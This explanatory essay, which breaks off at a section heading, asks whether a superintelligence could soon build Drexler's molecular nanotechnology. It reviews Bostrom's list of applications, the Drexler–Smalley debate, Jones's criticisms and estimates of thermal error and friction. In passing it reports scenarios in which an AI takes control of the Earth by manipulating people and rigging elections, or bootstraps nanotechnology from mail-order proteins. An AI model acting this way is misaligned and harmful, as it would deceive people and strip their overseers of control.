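# Molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence: how soon it could be built, and whether it could bring indefinite life, terraforming and lifelike virtual reality

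## What molecular nanotechnology is and why a superintelligence might build it soon

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which programmable machines would build products with each atom placed according to the design. Some writers call it molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing. The American engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has built such a system, and some scientists doubt that anybody can. Its supporters expect it to produce cheap goods of nearly every kind, medical devices smaller than a cell, and computers far denser than today's.

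A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific research. Some people argue that if we ever build one, it could soon finish the design work for molecular nanotechnology that human engineers have been unable to complete. They argue that this would make it possible to end ageing, remake other planets and create virtual worlds as vivid as real life. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published a version of this argument in 2003, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, still defends one.

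### What the machines would do

The central operation is mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically bringing reactive molecules together at a chosen place. A molecular tool is the molecule that touches the workpiece, designed either to deliver a reactive fragment to it or to pull an atom off it. An assembler is a single nanoscale device that builds structures this way under program control. A nanofactory is a large system of nanoscale machines that makes products of everyday size, possibly including copies of itself.

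Drexler claims less for molecular nanotechnology than his admirers do, and his calculations support only his narrower claim. He told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the subject, that the concept includes no "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. He has also called the phrase "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation. By contrast, *Engineering Utopia* (2012), a chapter of Luke Muehlhauser's e-book Intelligence Explosion, says that if a thing consists of atoms, molecular nanotechnology can probably make it, and that a block of diamond would be as easy to produce as a block of coal.

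### One small block, five ways of making it

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of LEGO bricks, protein synthesis to joining ready-made LEGO sets by hand, and mechanosynthesis to placing single bricks. To see the differences, suppose a customer orders a block of diamond two nanometres on a side, about 1,400 carbon atoms, with one nitrogen atom at a specified place inside it.

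A producer of nanomaterials (the powders, tubes and films that make up much of today's nanotechnology) could supply in bulk diamond grains not much bigger than this. But the producer controls only temperature, pressure and ingredients, so the grains would vary in size and shape, and the nitrogen would sit wherever it happened to be when the crystal formed.

A chip factory projects a pattern onto a surface, then etches material away or deposits it where the pattern allows. Transistor gates in the best commercial chips are now less than a hundred atoms across, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, and some of the equipment adds layers a single atom thick. But the pattern only sets the edges of regions. The process can't distinguish one atomic site from another within a region, and the customer's block, at about eleven atoms across, is smaller than the details the pattern can define.

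Chemists have more control than the comparison with a shaken bag suggests. Ordinary synthesis routinely produces small molecules that are all identical. The reacting molecules meet at random, but the chemist picks ingredients, catalysts and conditions so that only the wanted site reacts. This is harder in a large structure with many similar sites. If a block has a thousand nearly identical carbon sites, no reagent will react at only one chosen site.

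Synthetic biology comes closest to the proposal, because it is a form of programmable manufacture that already works. A biologist writes a gene, and ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, link amino acids in the order the gene specifies. But the building blocks are about twenty amino acids of roughly ten to twenty-five atoms each, and the product is a folded protein held in shape mostly by weak forces. Proteins can then make other materials, such as bone and wood, but no known enzyme makes diamond.

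In mechanosynthesis, a program would specify the site of each reaction. A positioning device would carry a tool holding a carbon fragment to the growing surface, press it there until a bond formed, withdraw, and return with the next fragment. The tool would bring nitrogen instead at the place specified for it. This would work even if neighbouring sites were chemically identical, because the tool would reach only one of them. Proponents call stiff, densely bonded solids of this kind "diamondoid", though chemists use that word for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons.

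### From Feynman to Drexler

Accounts of molecular nanotechnology usually start with the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". Feynman estimated that all the books ever written contained about a million billion bits, which would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide if each bit took a hundred atoms. He thought a hundred atoms would be enough because DNA uses about fifty per bit.

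Yudkowsky and Soares treat Feynman's 1959 prediction as a model of how to forecast technology from physics and living things. They calculate that a two-terabyte memory card holds one fifty-seventh of Feynman's library in a storage element 0.6 millimetres on a side. He had allowed about an eighth of a millimetre for the whole library. The prediction was impressive for its time, and Feynman was right about how small things could get. But the shrinking came from lithography, not from machines that place atoms one at a time, so his success is weaker evidence for molecular nanotechnology than it looks.

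Drexler's *Nanosystems* is an engineering study of what mechanosynthesis could build. Its designs are deliberately cautious, such as computers that work by sliding rods, which in 1992 were easier to analyse than electronic ones. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer titotal, calls Drexler's thesis an impressive first pass given the computers of 1991, but adds that the wider scientific community has viewed his assembler designs with extreme scepticism. Open Philanthropy names the physicist Richard Jones, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley and the Royal Society among his critics, and Drexler says they misunderstood him.

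### Bostrom's list

The claim about superintelligence has its standard form in a short paper of 2003. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reasons that a superintelligence would be better at research than any human being, and possibly better than all of them together. It is therefore likely that it would "speedily" develop any technology people can now foresee. Among the foreseeable ones he names mature molecular manufacturing, citing Drexler's 1986 book, and gives eight applications:

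- very powerful computers
- advanced weaponry
- space travel, including self-reproducing interstellar probes
- the elimination of ageing and disease
- fine control of mood, emotion and motivation
- uploading, which means scanning a brain and running the same processes on a computer so that memory and personality survive
- the revival of people whose bodies are in frozen storage
- fully realistic virtual reality

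The paper gives very little argument for the list beyond saying that a better researcher would develop these technologies sooner, and Bostrom himself calls it a cartoonish sketch. Later in the paper, he writes that a superintelligence could give people an "indefinite lifespan", either through nanomedicine that stops and reverses ageing or through uploading. "Indefinite" here means without a fixed limit, which is a weaker claim than immortality.

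The list includes space travel but not terraforming, the making of livable environments on other planets. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) suggests that small programmable machines could cut the time and cost of every terraforming method proposed so far, but it discusses molecular nanotechnology in general, without a superintelligence directing it. The claim that a superintelligence would soon terraform Mars therefore combines two claims that these texts make separately.

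Umbrello and Baum also ask whether the technology would benefit the world overall. They express its value, without assigning numbers, as a sum of seven terms: general wealth, the environment, military affairs, non-military surveillance, artificial intelligence, space travel, and anything else. They expect a modest benefit from greater wealth, since extra goods matter less to people who are already well off. The largest benefit may well be environmental, because cheap solar cells and cheap machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air might effectively solve climate change. Cheap precision weapons could help countries give up nuclear arms but could also arm small violent groups; Umbrello and Baum tentatively lean towards a net benefit. They leave surveillance undecided and count space travel as a large but not urgent benefit. They judge the effect on AI to be negative, because faster computers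 could speed up an AI's self-improvement and leave people less time to train it to behave well.

Umbrello and Baum's total is tentatively positive, but they warn that it could turn negative if violent groups or AI prove to be larger risks than climate change. They also concede that the total leaves out connections between its terms. This omission matters here because a superintelligence that builds molecular nanotechnology is one such connection. Bostrom had argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology because it could then protect people from nanotechnology's misuse, whereas in the opposite order people would have to survive both dangers in turn. Umbrello and Baum reply that a later version of this argument assumes nanotechnology would do net harm without an AI to guide it, an assumption their total does not firmly support.

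### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the case for expecting molecular nanotechnology and its benefits soon after superintelligence needs all of the following.

1. Physics allows programmable machines that build to atomic precision.
2. A path leads to them from the tools people have now.
3. The obstacles on that path are mainly intellectual, so that more intelligence removes them.
4. The physical work that remains, in experiments, construction and scaling up, can go quickly.
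5. The promised applications follow once manufacture is exact and cheap.

Each added premise makes it less likely that the whole argument holds. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all of them are true is about one in three.

Living cells are the most accessible evidence that physics allows tiny programmable factories. As Yudkowsky and Soares remark, algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that copy themselves in less than a day. Every one of them contains ribosomes that follow instructions. But living cells can't show whether dry, stiff, diamond-like factories are possible.

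The LEGO comparison can also be used to argue that molecular nanotechnology would be hard to build. *For FAI: Is "Molecular Nanotechnology" putting our best foot forward?*, an essay that a materials scientist posted on the discussion site LessWrong in 2013, likens building it to trying to make arbitrary LEGO structures by shaking the bin while blindfolded ("FAI" stands for friendly AI). This is a fair point about the first machine capable of mechanosynthesis, which has to be built without mechanosynthesis. Yudkowsky and Soares propose starting with ribosomes, which make proteins that could serve as tools for making smaller and stiffer tools.

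On the third premise, they say the engineering seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they do not expect testing to take very long. The materials scientist doubts that a chemist with a few bottles of reagents would need only more intelligence to build a working assembler. Moving single atoms means overcoming large binding energies, and the equations of quantum mechanics get rapidly harder to solve as particles are added.

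The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a more general doubt about how much power intelligence brings. He was criticising Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and is quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size on the way to humans brought a huge gain in power. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. The objection has some force, but it concerns general power over the world, whereas designing molecules is closer to the kind of work where intelligence plainly helps.

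Enthusiasts agree on what molecular nanotechnology could achieve but differ on how. In Muehlhauser's chapter, lifelike virtual reality comes from computing power, because atomically precise manufacturing would produce enormously better computers that could simulate whole worlds. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, expects nanorobots in the body and brain to provide both greatly extended life and virtual reality for all the senses. These two routes need different technologies besides precise manufacturing, since a faster computer can't by itself get a signal into a nerve. Ageing and terraforming also have their own requirements, so each has to be examined separately.

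### What "quickly" could mean

Bostrom gave no figure for "speedily". His 2003 paper uses the phrase "days rather than years" to describe the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, not the time a superintelligence would then need to build anything.

Fast thinking alone does not determine how soon nanotechnology could be built, because it speeds up only part of the work. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

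The same calculation applies to research. As an illustration, suppose human engineers would need thirty years to develop molecular nanotechnology. A superintelligence that thinks 10,000 times faster, the minimum Yudkowsky and Soares expect, could do thirty years of thinking in about a day. Nearly all of the project's time would then be spent waiting for physical processes.

| Reading of "quickly" | Room left for physical work | What it demands |
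|---|---|---|
| Days (say ten) | Less than a thousandth of the thirty years | Calculation replaces almost every experiment, the first designs work, and existing laboratories can make the parts to order |
| A few years (say three) | About a tenth | Experiments stay necessary, but the AI chooses them well, runs many at once, and has laboratories at its disposal |
| A few decades | Nearly all of it, or a tenth of a programme that would take humans three centuries | Physics allows the machines and a path exists; thought need not replace much laboratory work |

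The physical share isn't fixed, because a cleverer experimenter learns more from each trial and can run more trials at once, as Yudkowsky and Soares also argue. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, another essay from the same online community, disputes the shortest timeline. It argues that most of what an AI would have to learn is extremely specific to nanomachines, so unrelated experiments would not teach it. The essay concludes that people who controlled the AI could delay this step by years if they wanted to and had some cooperation from the rest of the world. That conclusion is about deliberate delay, so it would not apply to an AI with willing owners and a large laboratory.

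To make such disputes easier to resolve, *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, recommends picking one concretely defined technology, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they can use, and only then estimating how long the technology would take to develop. Most statements about superintelligence and nanotechnology don't specify the workers, their speed or their machinery.

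How much the timing matters depends on what a person hopes for or fears. If someone fears that an AI will seize power overnight, it matters whether building the technology would take days or years. For someone who hopes to escape old age, thirty years may be soon enough, depending on how old they are now.

### Who makes the claim now, and who would drop it

Bostrom's later statements are broader and rely less on nanotechnology. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 8*, his book *Superintelligence* lists technology research as one of six "superpowers" an AI might have. It counts as a superpower only if the AI's ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) expect rapid progress towards "technological maturity", meaning control over nature close to the maximum that is feasible. They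 write that technology that frees human lifespan from biological ageing would plausibly arrive "not long after" superintelligence. They mention nanotechnology in a footnote, alongside biotechnology and digital minds, as one possible means. They say that they treat such developments as assumptions and do not offer sufficient evidence for them.

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* notes that Yudkowsky's story of an AI that starts with mail-order proteins to build nanotechnology is at least ten years old. In 2025, his and Soares's best guess was still that a superintelligence could work out the kind of nanotechnology Drexler described. They add that this guess "isn't critical" to their book, whose AI takeover scenario doesn't involve atomically precise manufacturing.

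That concession answers much of the complaint in *For FAI*. The materials scientist accepts that an AI smarter than people could take control of the Earth, and thinks it could do so by manipulating people and rigging elections. Adding nanotechnology makes the story sound more vivid but makes it less probable, because two things must now come true instead of one. It also puts off physicists and chemists, because the story seems to them to ignore a lot of physics.

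One answer under the post was that nanotechnology was only ever a stand-in for a dozen powerful inventions, any of which would be enough. This is a reasonable reply about danger. It also helps the hopeful case, since medicine might defeat ageing without assemblers, but then the forecast is no longer about molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky answered by pointing to *Nanosystems*. A commenter who had tried to make a career in the field between 1997 and 2003 thought that Drexler has the physics right, that the engineering effort is harder to judge, and that an AI would need longer than Yudkowsky expects unless it had very powerful quantum computers.

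## Whether physics allows a molecular factory

Drexler had no machine to show, so he used calculations to argue that physics permits molecular nanotechnology. He made an early version of that case in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991), supervised by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. *Nanosystems* followed a year later. In its opening pages, quoted in a review on the technology site Slashdot, he writes that "our ability to model molecular machines has far outrun our ability to make them".

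Drexler's *Nanosystems* is mostly about whether a finished molecular factory could run. It begins with the physics that limits any very small machine, such as thermal motion, unwanted reactions, radiation damage and friction. Drexler then designs rods, bearings, gears, motors and computers within those limits and combines them into a factory. The last two of the book's sixteen chapters cover how to get from present-day tools to the first such factory.

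### The figures in *Nanosystems*

Drexler opens with a list of devices and capabilities that he considers both physically possible and practically realisable. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, reproduces it. These are the entries that matter most for manufacturing:

- positioning of reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres
- more than a million mechanosynthetic operations per second by each device
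- a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds, which is a little less than three hours
- moving parts that cycle about a billion times a second
- motors that convert more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre
- cooling that removes about 100,000 watts from a cubic centimetre at room temperature
- production systems that double the stock of equipment in under 10,000 seconds

The output figures are less extreme than they look. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so 5 × 10¹⁵ devices, each adding a million atoms a second, one at a time, could build it in 10,000 seconds. Rintamaki gives about four million atoms for the assembler arm in *Nanosystems*, so 5 × 10¹⁵ of these arms would weigh less than half a gram in total. Each arm would take about four seconds to handle as many atoms as it contains.

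This speed comes from small size. A factory robot with a metre-long arm might make one stroke a second. A 100-nanometre arm whose tip moves at the same speed makes ten million strokes a second, because each stroke is ten million times shorter.

Arms would do only part of the work in Drexler's factory. He assigns the repetitive steps to "molecular mills", which would work much like a bottling plant. Belts and rollers would carry tools past a stream of workpieces, and each station would repeat the same reaction. Other machines would then join the small blocks into larger ones, in stages, until the products reached everyday size. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's description of an assembler arm bent over with its tip pressed to a block on a conveyor belt.

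Every station needs a reaction that runs in the intended direction. For example, a hydrogen atom has to be removed from a diamond surface before a carbon atom can bond there. A commonly proposed tool for this ends in a bare carbon atom with a triple bond to the carbon behind it. Hydrogen binds to such a carbon about 1.5 electronvolts more strongly than to diamond. The typical energy of thermal motion is kT, Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the absolute temperature. One electronvolt is nearly forty times kT at room temperature, so a hydrogen atom that has moved to the tool practically never goes back. Steps that deposit an atom are harder to arrange, because the tool has to bind the atom less strongly than the workpiece does.

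Heat limits how fast a molecular factory could run. If placing each atom wasted one electronvolt, making a kilogram of product would release about eight million joules. Spread over 10,000 seconds, that is 800 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. But figures for individual components don't show that a whole machine would work. A cubic centimetre packed with motors of the power Drexler lists would convert a billion watts, while his cooling system could remove only 100,000 watts of heat. The block could therefore run at full power only if less than 0.01% of that power turned into heat inside it.

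Drexler also lists logic gates that dissipate less than 10⁻²¹ joules each time they switch. This is below the minimum of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing one bit of information at room temperature, but that minimum applies only to erasure. A gate that can run backwards, returning the energy that set it, may dissipate less, and Drexler's sliding rods work this way.

### How far heat moves a tool

At room temperature every part of a machine jitters, and a tool that jitters too far will react at the wrong site. The size of the jitter follows from a short argument. Treat the tool as a mass on a spring of stiffness *k*. When it strays by a distance *x*, the spring stores an energy of ½*kx*². Thermal motion supplies an average of ½kT to each such spring, so the typical displacement is

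σ = √(kT / *k*),

where the *k* below the line is the stiffness. Freitas, in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, puts this classical formula within about 10% of the full quantum result at body temperature, as long as the displacement is larger than about 0.01 nanometres.

Suppose the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre, which good scanning probe microscopes can match. A hundred-gram weight would stretch a spring that soft by ten centimetres. At room temperature (300 K), kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules and the displacement is 0.02 nanometres. At 4 K, the temperature of liquid helium, it is about 0.002 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, so the tool strays by about 13% of a bond length at room temperature and about 1.5% at 4 K.

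Cooling the tool below 4 K would gain little. Freitas also considers a single carbon atom held by one bond, which he assumes has a stiffness of 440 newtons per metre. Quantum mechanics makes the atom's position uncertain by about 0.004 nanometres even at absolute zero, which is more than the thermal motion of the whole tool at 4 K.

The error rate depends on how far a tool can stray before the displacement counts as an error. Neighbouring sites on a common diamond surface are 0.252 nanometres apart, so a tool displaced by half that distance, 0.126 nanometres, is as close to the wrong site as to the right one. A stricter limit would be half a bond length, 0.077 nanometres. Thermal displacements follow a bell curve, and the table gives the chance that a tool at 300 K is beyond each limit, in the direction of one neighbour, when it reacts.

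| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nm) | Chance of straying 0.126 nm | Chance of straying 0.077 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.029 | 6 in a million | 4 in a thousand |
| 10 | 0.020 | 3 in ten billion | 8 in a hundred thousand |
| 20 | 0.014 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 4 in a hundred million |

Doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 newtons per metre cuts the error rate by a factor of several hundred million under the looser limit. This is why Drexler wanted thick, stubby arms and stiff materials. At 4 K and 10 newtons per metre, the looser limit is more than fifty times the typical displacement, so thermal errors of this kind almost never happen.

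The acceptable error rate depends on the product. Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's smallest assembler design, with about a hundred moving parts and twenty million atoms, could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations, while he expected mature systems to achieve one in 10¹⁵. At one error in 10⁸, and with one operation per atom, about four in five copies of that small assembler would have no errors. Under the looser limit, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre is enough for one error in 10⁸, while one in 10¹⁵ requires about 17.

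Even the mature standard of one error in 10¹⁵ would leave some fifty billion misplaced atoms in a kilogram of diamond. Because a large product has to keep working despite such faults, Drexler devotes part of his factory chapter to redundancy.

The spring model is a fair first estimate, but it makes the machine look more reliable than it would be, for several reasons. One is that it considers the arm's position at only a single instant in each reaction. An arm with four million atoms and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre vibrates about two billion times a second, so it has about two thousand chances to stray during a one-microsecond operation. If the tool could react throughout that time, the error rate in the middle row would rise from 3 in ten billion to about one in two million. Drexler addresses this with models in which the reaction is possible only for part of the stroke.

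The stiffness requirement also applies to the whole chain from the tool through the arm and its joints to the base, and back up to the workpiece. The displacements of springs in a chain add up, so one soft link makes the whole chain soft. Freitas gives a stiffness of only about 0.1 newtons per metre for a contact between atoms that touch without bonding. A tool resting on one such contact would stray by 0.2 nanometres, more than a bond length. To be as stiff as the example requires, a bearing has to spread the load over a hundred or more of these contacts.

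The surface also attracts the tool, and this attraction works against the spring and grows as the gap closes. In atomic force microscopes, it makes a soft probe suddenly jump into contact with the surface. Finally, a tool in exactly the right place can still cause the wrong reaction or fail to let go. The formula covers only position, so it doesn't answer Smalley's criticism, which was about chemistry.

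### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs (hollow cages of sixty carbon atoms), argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He reasoned that all the bonds around a reacting atom affect one another, so a machine that steers the reaction must control every atom nearby, perhaps ten or so, with a separate manipulator for each. The manipulators are also made of atoms, and there isn't room for them all. He called this the problem of fat fingers. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the manipulator carrying it and not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes him as saying that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers".

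Drexler (2003) replied in an open letter that his proposed assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, "neither have nor need" such fingers. In his designs, one tool brings one reactive group to one site. The surrounding atoms don't need to be gripped because their bonds to the solid hold them in place. Rintamaki adds that the working end of a tool can be as narrow as two or three atoms, such as the single carbon monoxide molecule that microscopists attach to their probes.

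The fat-fingers argument doesn't prove that a molecular factory is impossible. It assumes a machine that nobody had proposed, and by 2003 a Japanese group had already used an atomic force microscope to pick single silicon atoms off a silicon surface and put them back. The sticky-fingers problem is more serious. An atom doesn't have to stay on its tool, since it will tend to go wherever it binds more strongly. But for every kind of step, researchers have to find a tool that grips its cargo strongly enough to carry it and weakly enough to release it, and then a way to reload the tool. Each step also has to succeed the first time, because an atom on a strongly bonded surface typically can't be moved again once it has landed (Schofield, Fisher and colleagues, 2025, *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices*).

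Drexler and Smalley debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, in an exchange reproduced as *Drexler Smalley Debate*. Smalley moved from his objection about fingers to one about solvents. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes need water and that a factory dependent on water could make only the kinds of things living creatures make, which excludes steel and silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factory would use neither enzymes nor solvents, because machinery would bring the molecules together.

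Drexler wrote to the magazine again the next June, in a letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004). He said he knew of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled chemical synthesis needs water. That claim is too broad, since manufacturers grow diamond films from methane and hydrogen gas, and chipmakers also deposit silicon from gases. Neither process targets single sites, though, so these examples rebut Smalley's general rule without showing that Drexler's alternative works.

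Smalley also insisted that pressing two molecules together does not determine how they react, because many nearby atoms move during a reaction and several products may be possible. But a force of one nanonewton acting over 0.1 nanometres supplies 24 times the thermal energy kT at room temperature, and lowering the barrier to a reaction by that amount speeds it up about thirty billion times. The same push can also speed up unwanted reactions. Whether the wanted reaction dominates depends on the tool and surface, so chemists have to calculate or test each case.

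Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate with Smalley. Drexler did win the arguments about fingers and water, and Smalley could not name a physical law that an assembler would break. But Drexler had no laboratory demonstration of a complete reaction cycle.

### Sticking, friction and parts that rearrange themselves

Richard Jones, a polymer physicist, makes a more modest and more troublesome criticism. In his book *Soft Machines* (2004), he accepts that nanomachines are possible, since cells are full of them, but he has doubts about rigid ones. At this scale everything shakes, surfaces stick together and water is effectively as thick as treacle. Cells exploit these conditions, and Jones expects successful designs to do the same, whereas Drexler's designs have to suppress them. A reader of his Soft Machines blog suggested to him that he does not claim Drexler's machines couldn't work, only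 that they may not be the most efficient way to achieve the goal.

Two flat diamond faces, each ten nanometres square and in contact without bonding, attract each other with an energy of roughly two thousand times kT, so thermal motion will never separate them. Drexler uses this attraction to hold components in place. In a bearing, the parts remain in contact, so the total attraction matters less than how much it varies as one surface slides over the other.

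That variation can be very small. Atoms on a surface form a row of bumps. If two surfaces have the same spacing, all the bumps interlock and must climb over one another at once. If the spacings differ, some atoms climb while others descend, and the forces nearly cancel. For a shaft with nine evenly spaced rows of atoms inside a sleeve with fourteen, the pattern of forces repeats 126 times in each turn, and the remaining variation is so small that it barely affects the shaft's rotation.

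Freitas and Merkle reply to critics that designers have known about sticking for decades. Feynman suggested in 1959 that tiny bearings should run dry, and Drexler analysed symmetrical low-friction bearings in 1987. Experiments have since given the idea some support. According to Physics Today's *Superlubricity*, researchers have observed almost frictionless sliding in various systems.

Simulated parts can do better still. *Nanosystems* reports no measurements of bearings, but *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines* (2017) estimates the drag in a hypothetical joint that turns on single carbon bonds inside a rigid housing of what proponents call diamondoid. The estimated drag coefficient is 2 × 10⁻³⁵ kg m²/s at room temperature. At a billion turns a second, the joint would waste about 8 × 10⁻²⁵ joules per turn, or one five-thousandth of kT. If real joints came close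 to that, their friction would add little to the factory's heat. However, the paper simulated one isolated joint. A working gear train also carries loads, and it loses energy as vibrations spread from each part to its neighbours.

Jones's worry about Brownian motion, the jostling of small objects by the molecules around them, applies most strongly to machines in water. Drexler's factory keeps its machinery in a vacuum, where the parts are disturbed only by their own thermal vibrations, which the spring formula covers. The factory does not need extreme cold. Another reader on Soft Machines remarked that the analyses in *Nanosystems* generally assume room temperature.

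The vacuum also creates a difficulty, because raw materials must get in while water and oxygen stay out. Drexler proposes a series of molecular gates, each with a pocket shaped to fit the wanted molecule. If a single gate let through one wrong molecule in a thousand, five independent gates in a row would let through one in 10¹⁵. In theory this is ample, but it assumes that the gates fail independently and that nothing in the liquid clogs them. Nobody can check either assumption without building some gates.

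The stability of the parts may be the hardest of Jones's points to answer in general. Atoms at a freshly cut surface have unsatisfied bonds, and they often rearrange to pair them up. On the silicon surface the Japanese group worked on, for example, the outermost layers settle into a pattern whose repeating unit covers 49 times the area of the original one. A gear a few nanometres wide is nearly all surface, so it might not keep its shape if it is designed with every atom in the position it would have inside a crystal.

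The standard remedy is to cap the loose bonds, usually with hydrogen, which makes flat diamond surfaces very stable. Sharp edges, strained rings and surfaces under load need to be studied separately for each part. The first of the blog's two readers pointed to a planetary gear, one of the few nanomachines that supporters have designed in full atomic detail, which ran without trouble in a simulation at room temperature. This is some evidence for the design, since a hopeless one would have fallen apart at once. But at a billion turns a second, a simulated nanosecond covers only one turn, while a gear that ran for a year would make about 3 × 10¹⁶ turns.

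### What living cells prove

Many supporters consider biology their best evidence. Freitas quotes the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Jean-Marie Lehn, who considers natural processes proof that highly complex systems can be built from molecular components. Drexler also started from biology. He argued in 1981, in the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, that people who could design proteins would be able to make molecular machinery that positions reactive groups with atomic precision.

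Cells settle several questions about what physics allows. The most startling item on Drexler's list is probably the factory that doubles itself in under 10,000 seconds, but the gut bacterium *E. coli* doubles in about 1,200 seconds when it has plenty of food. An enzyme can also perform about a million operations a second if the reaction is simple, as carbonic anhydrase does when it helps blood carry carbon dioxide.

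Cells show that molecular machinery can be accurate without being stiff. A ribosome adds perhaps twenty amino acids a second and gets roughly one in several thousand wrong. Bacteria copying their DNA make at most about one lasting mistake per billion letters, which beats the standard for Drexler's smallest assembler, even though thermal motion constantly bends their soft, wet parts. The copying enzyme checks each new letter and removes most of the wrong ones, and repair enzymes later catch most of those it missed. A machine that checks its own work can therefore tolerate much less precise movements.

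But cells do all this by methods that Drexler's factory would not use. Their parts find each other by drifting through water. Proteins fold because water pushes their oily portions together, and they work by flexing. In a dry vacuum they would do none of this. The example of cells therefore doesn't settle whether a factory of stiff parts in a vacuum could copy itself, or whether a factory of either kind could make nearly anything people want.

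In *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, an online discussion of Jones's criticism, a defender of Drexler says that *Nanosystems* mainly tries to show that capabilities biology doesn't already have are feasible. This is a good description, and it means that biology can't be the proof that those capabilities are feasible.

The absence of diamond machinery in nature is only weak evidence against its feasibility. Evolution works by small changes to things that already live, and it has no way to set up a vacuum chamber first. It also never made a jet engine, which physics allows. Jones argues more persuasively that the only molecular machines known to work share a style of design, and that engineers who abandon it lose the benefit of four billion years of testing.

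### Permission and design

Drexler's calculations support fairly well the claim that no law of physics, such as the conservation of energy or the limits set by thermal motion, rules out a molecular factory. The errors, friction and heat he estimated are small enough, with margin to spare, and neither Smalley nor Jones identified a law that such a factory must break.

The claim that a particular design would work is much stronger than the claim that physics allows a molecular factory. It requires a definite arrangement of atoms, a reaction for each step in building it, and good reason to think that the parts would run together for as long as the job takes. Drexler knew that *Nanosystems* falls well short of this. He treats the robot arm mostly as a solid shape with the average stiffness of the material, without specifying where each atom goes, and Rintamaki remarks that the design is not well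 understood. Nobody has published an atom-by-atom plan for a complete assembler. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that Freitas and Merkle founded to develop the technology, keeps a list of unresolved technical challenges.

In an appendix on what he calls theoretical applied science, Drexler defends leaving out detail. He argues that an engineer who wants only to show that some minimum performance is possible can choose simple parts, assume pessimistic values and leave wide margins. If the margins are wide enough, the missing details shouldn't matter. This reasoning is sound for a rod or a bearing but weaker for a factory, because the missing details include the chemical reactions, and no safety margin helps if a needed reaction doesn't happen.

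The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reached a similar conclusion in 2006. Its report *A Matter of Size* reviewed the federal nanotechnology programme and examined molecular manufacturing. The committee accepted that people can make theoretical calculations about such systems, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which cycles of reactions they would achieve, or how fast, accurate and energy-efficient they would be. It therefore had no confidence in forecasts of how perfect or complex the products could become, and it recommended funding researchers who could connect the models to experimental results.

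Later reviews of *Nanosystems* are scarce. Rintamaki thinks the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would be slower or weaker than Drexler suggests. He also thinks the book already answers Jones's main criticisms. However, his published review covers only the first five chapters, up to positional uncertainty. He lists the chapters on errors, heat and mechanosynthesis, which cover most of the hard questions, as still to come.

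Drexler's plan has a great deal of slack in speed, but much less in accuracy. If each arm managed a thousand operations a second instead of a million, the half gram of arms would need about four months to make a kilogram, but 400 grams of them would bring the time back to three hours. An arm would still handle as many atoms as it contains in little more than an hour. If the error rate of the small assembler rose a thousandfold, from one in 10⁸ to one in 10⁵, each copy would contain about two hundred misplaced atoms and would probably fail unless it could find and correct them.

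A superintelligence would not have to use Drexler's designs. It might choose a softer machine with error-checking borrowed from cells, or a hybrid that nobody has thought of. This makes the argument's first premise easier to accept, since it requires only some programmable machine that builds to atomic precision. But Drexler's figures for speed, strength and cost are for his stiff, dry factory, and can't be assumed to hold for a different machine.

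## What has been assembled atom by atom so far

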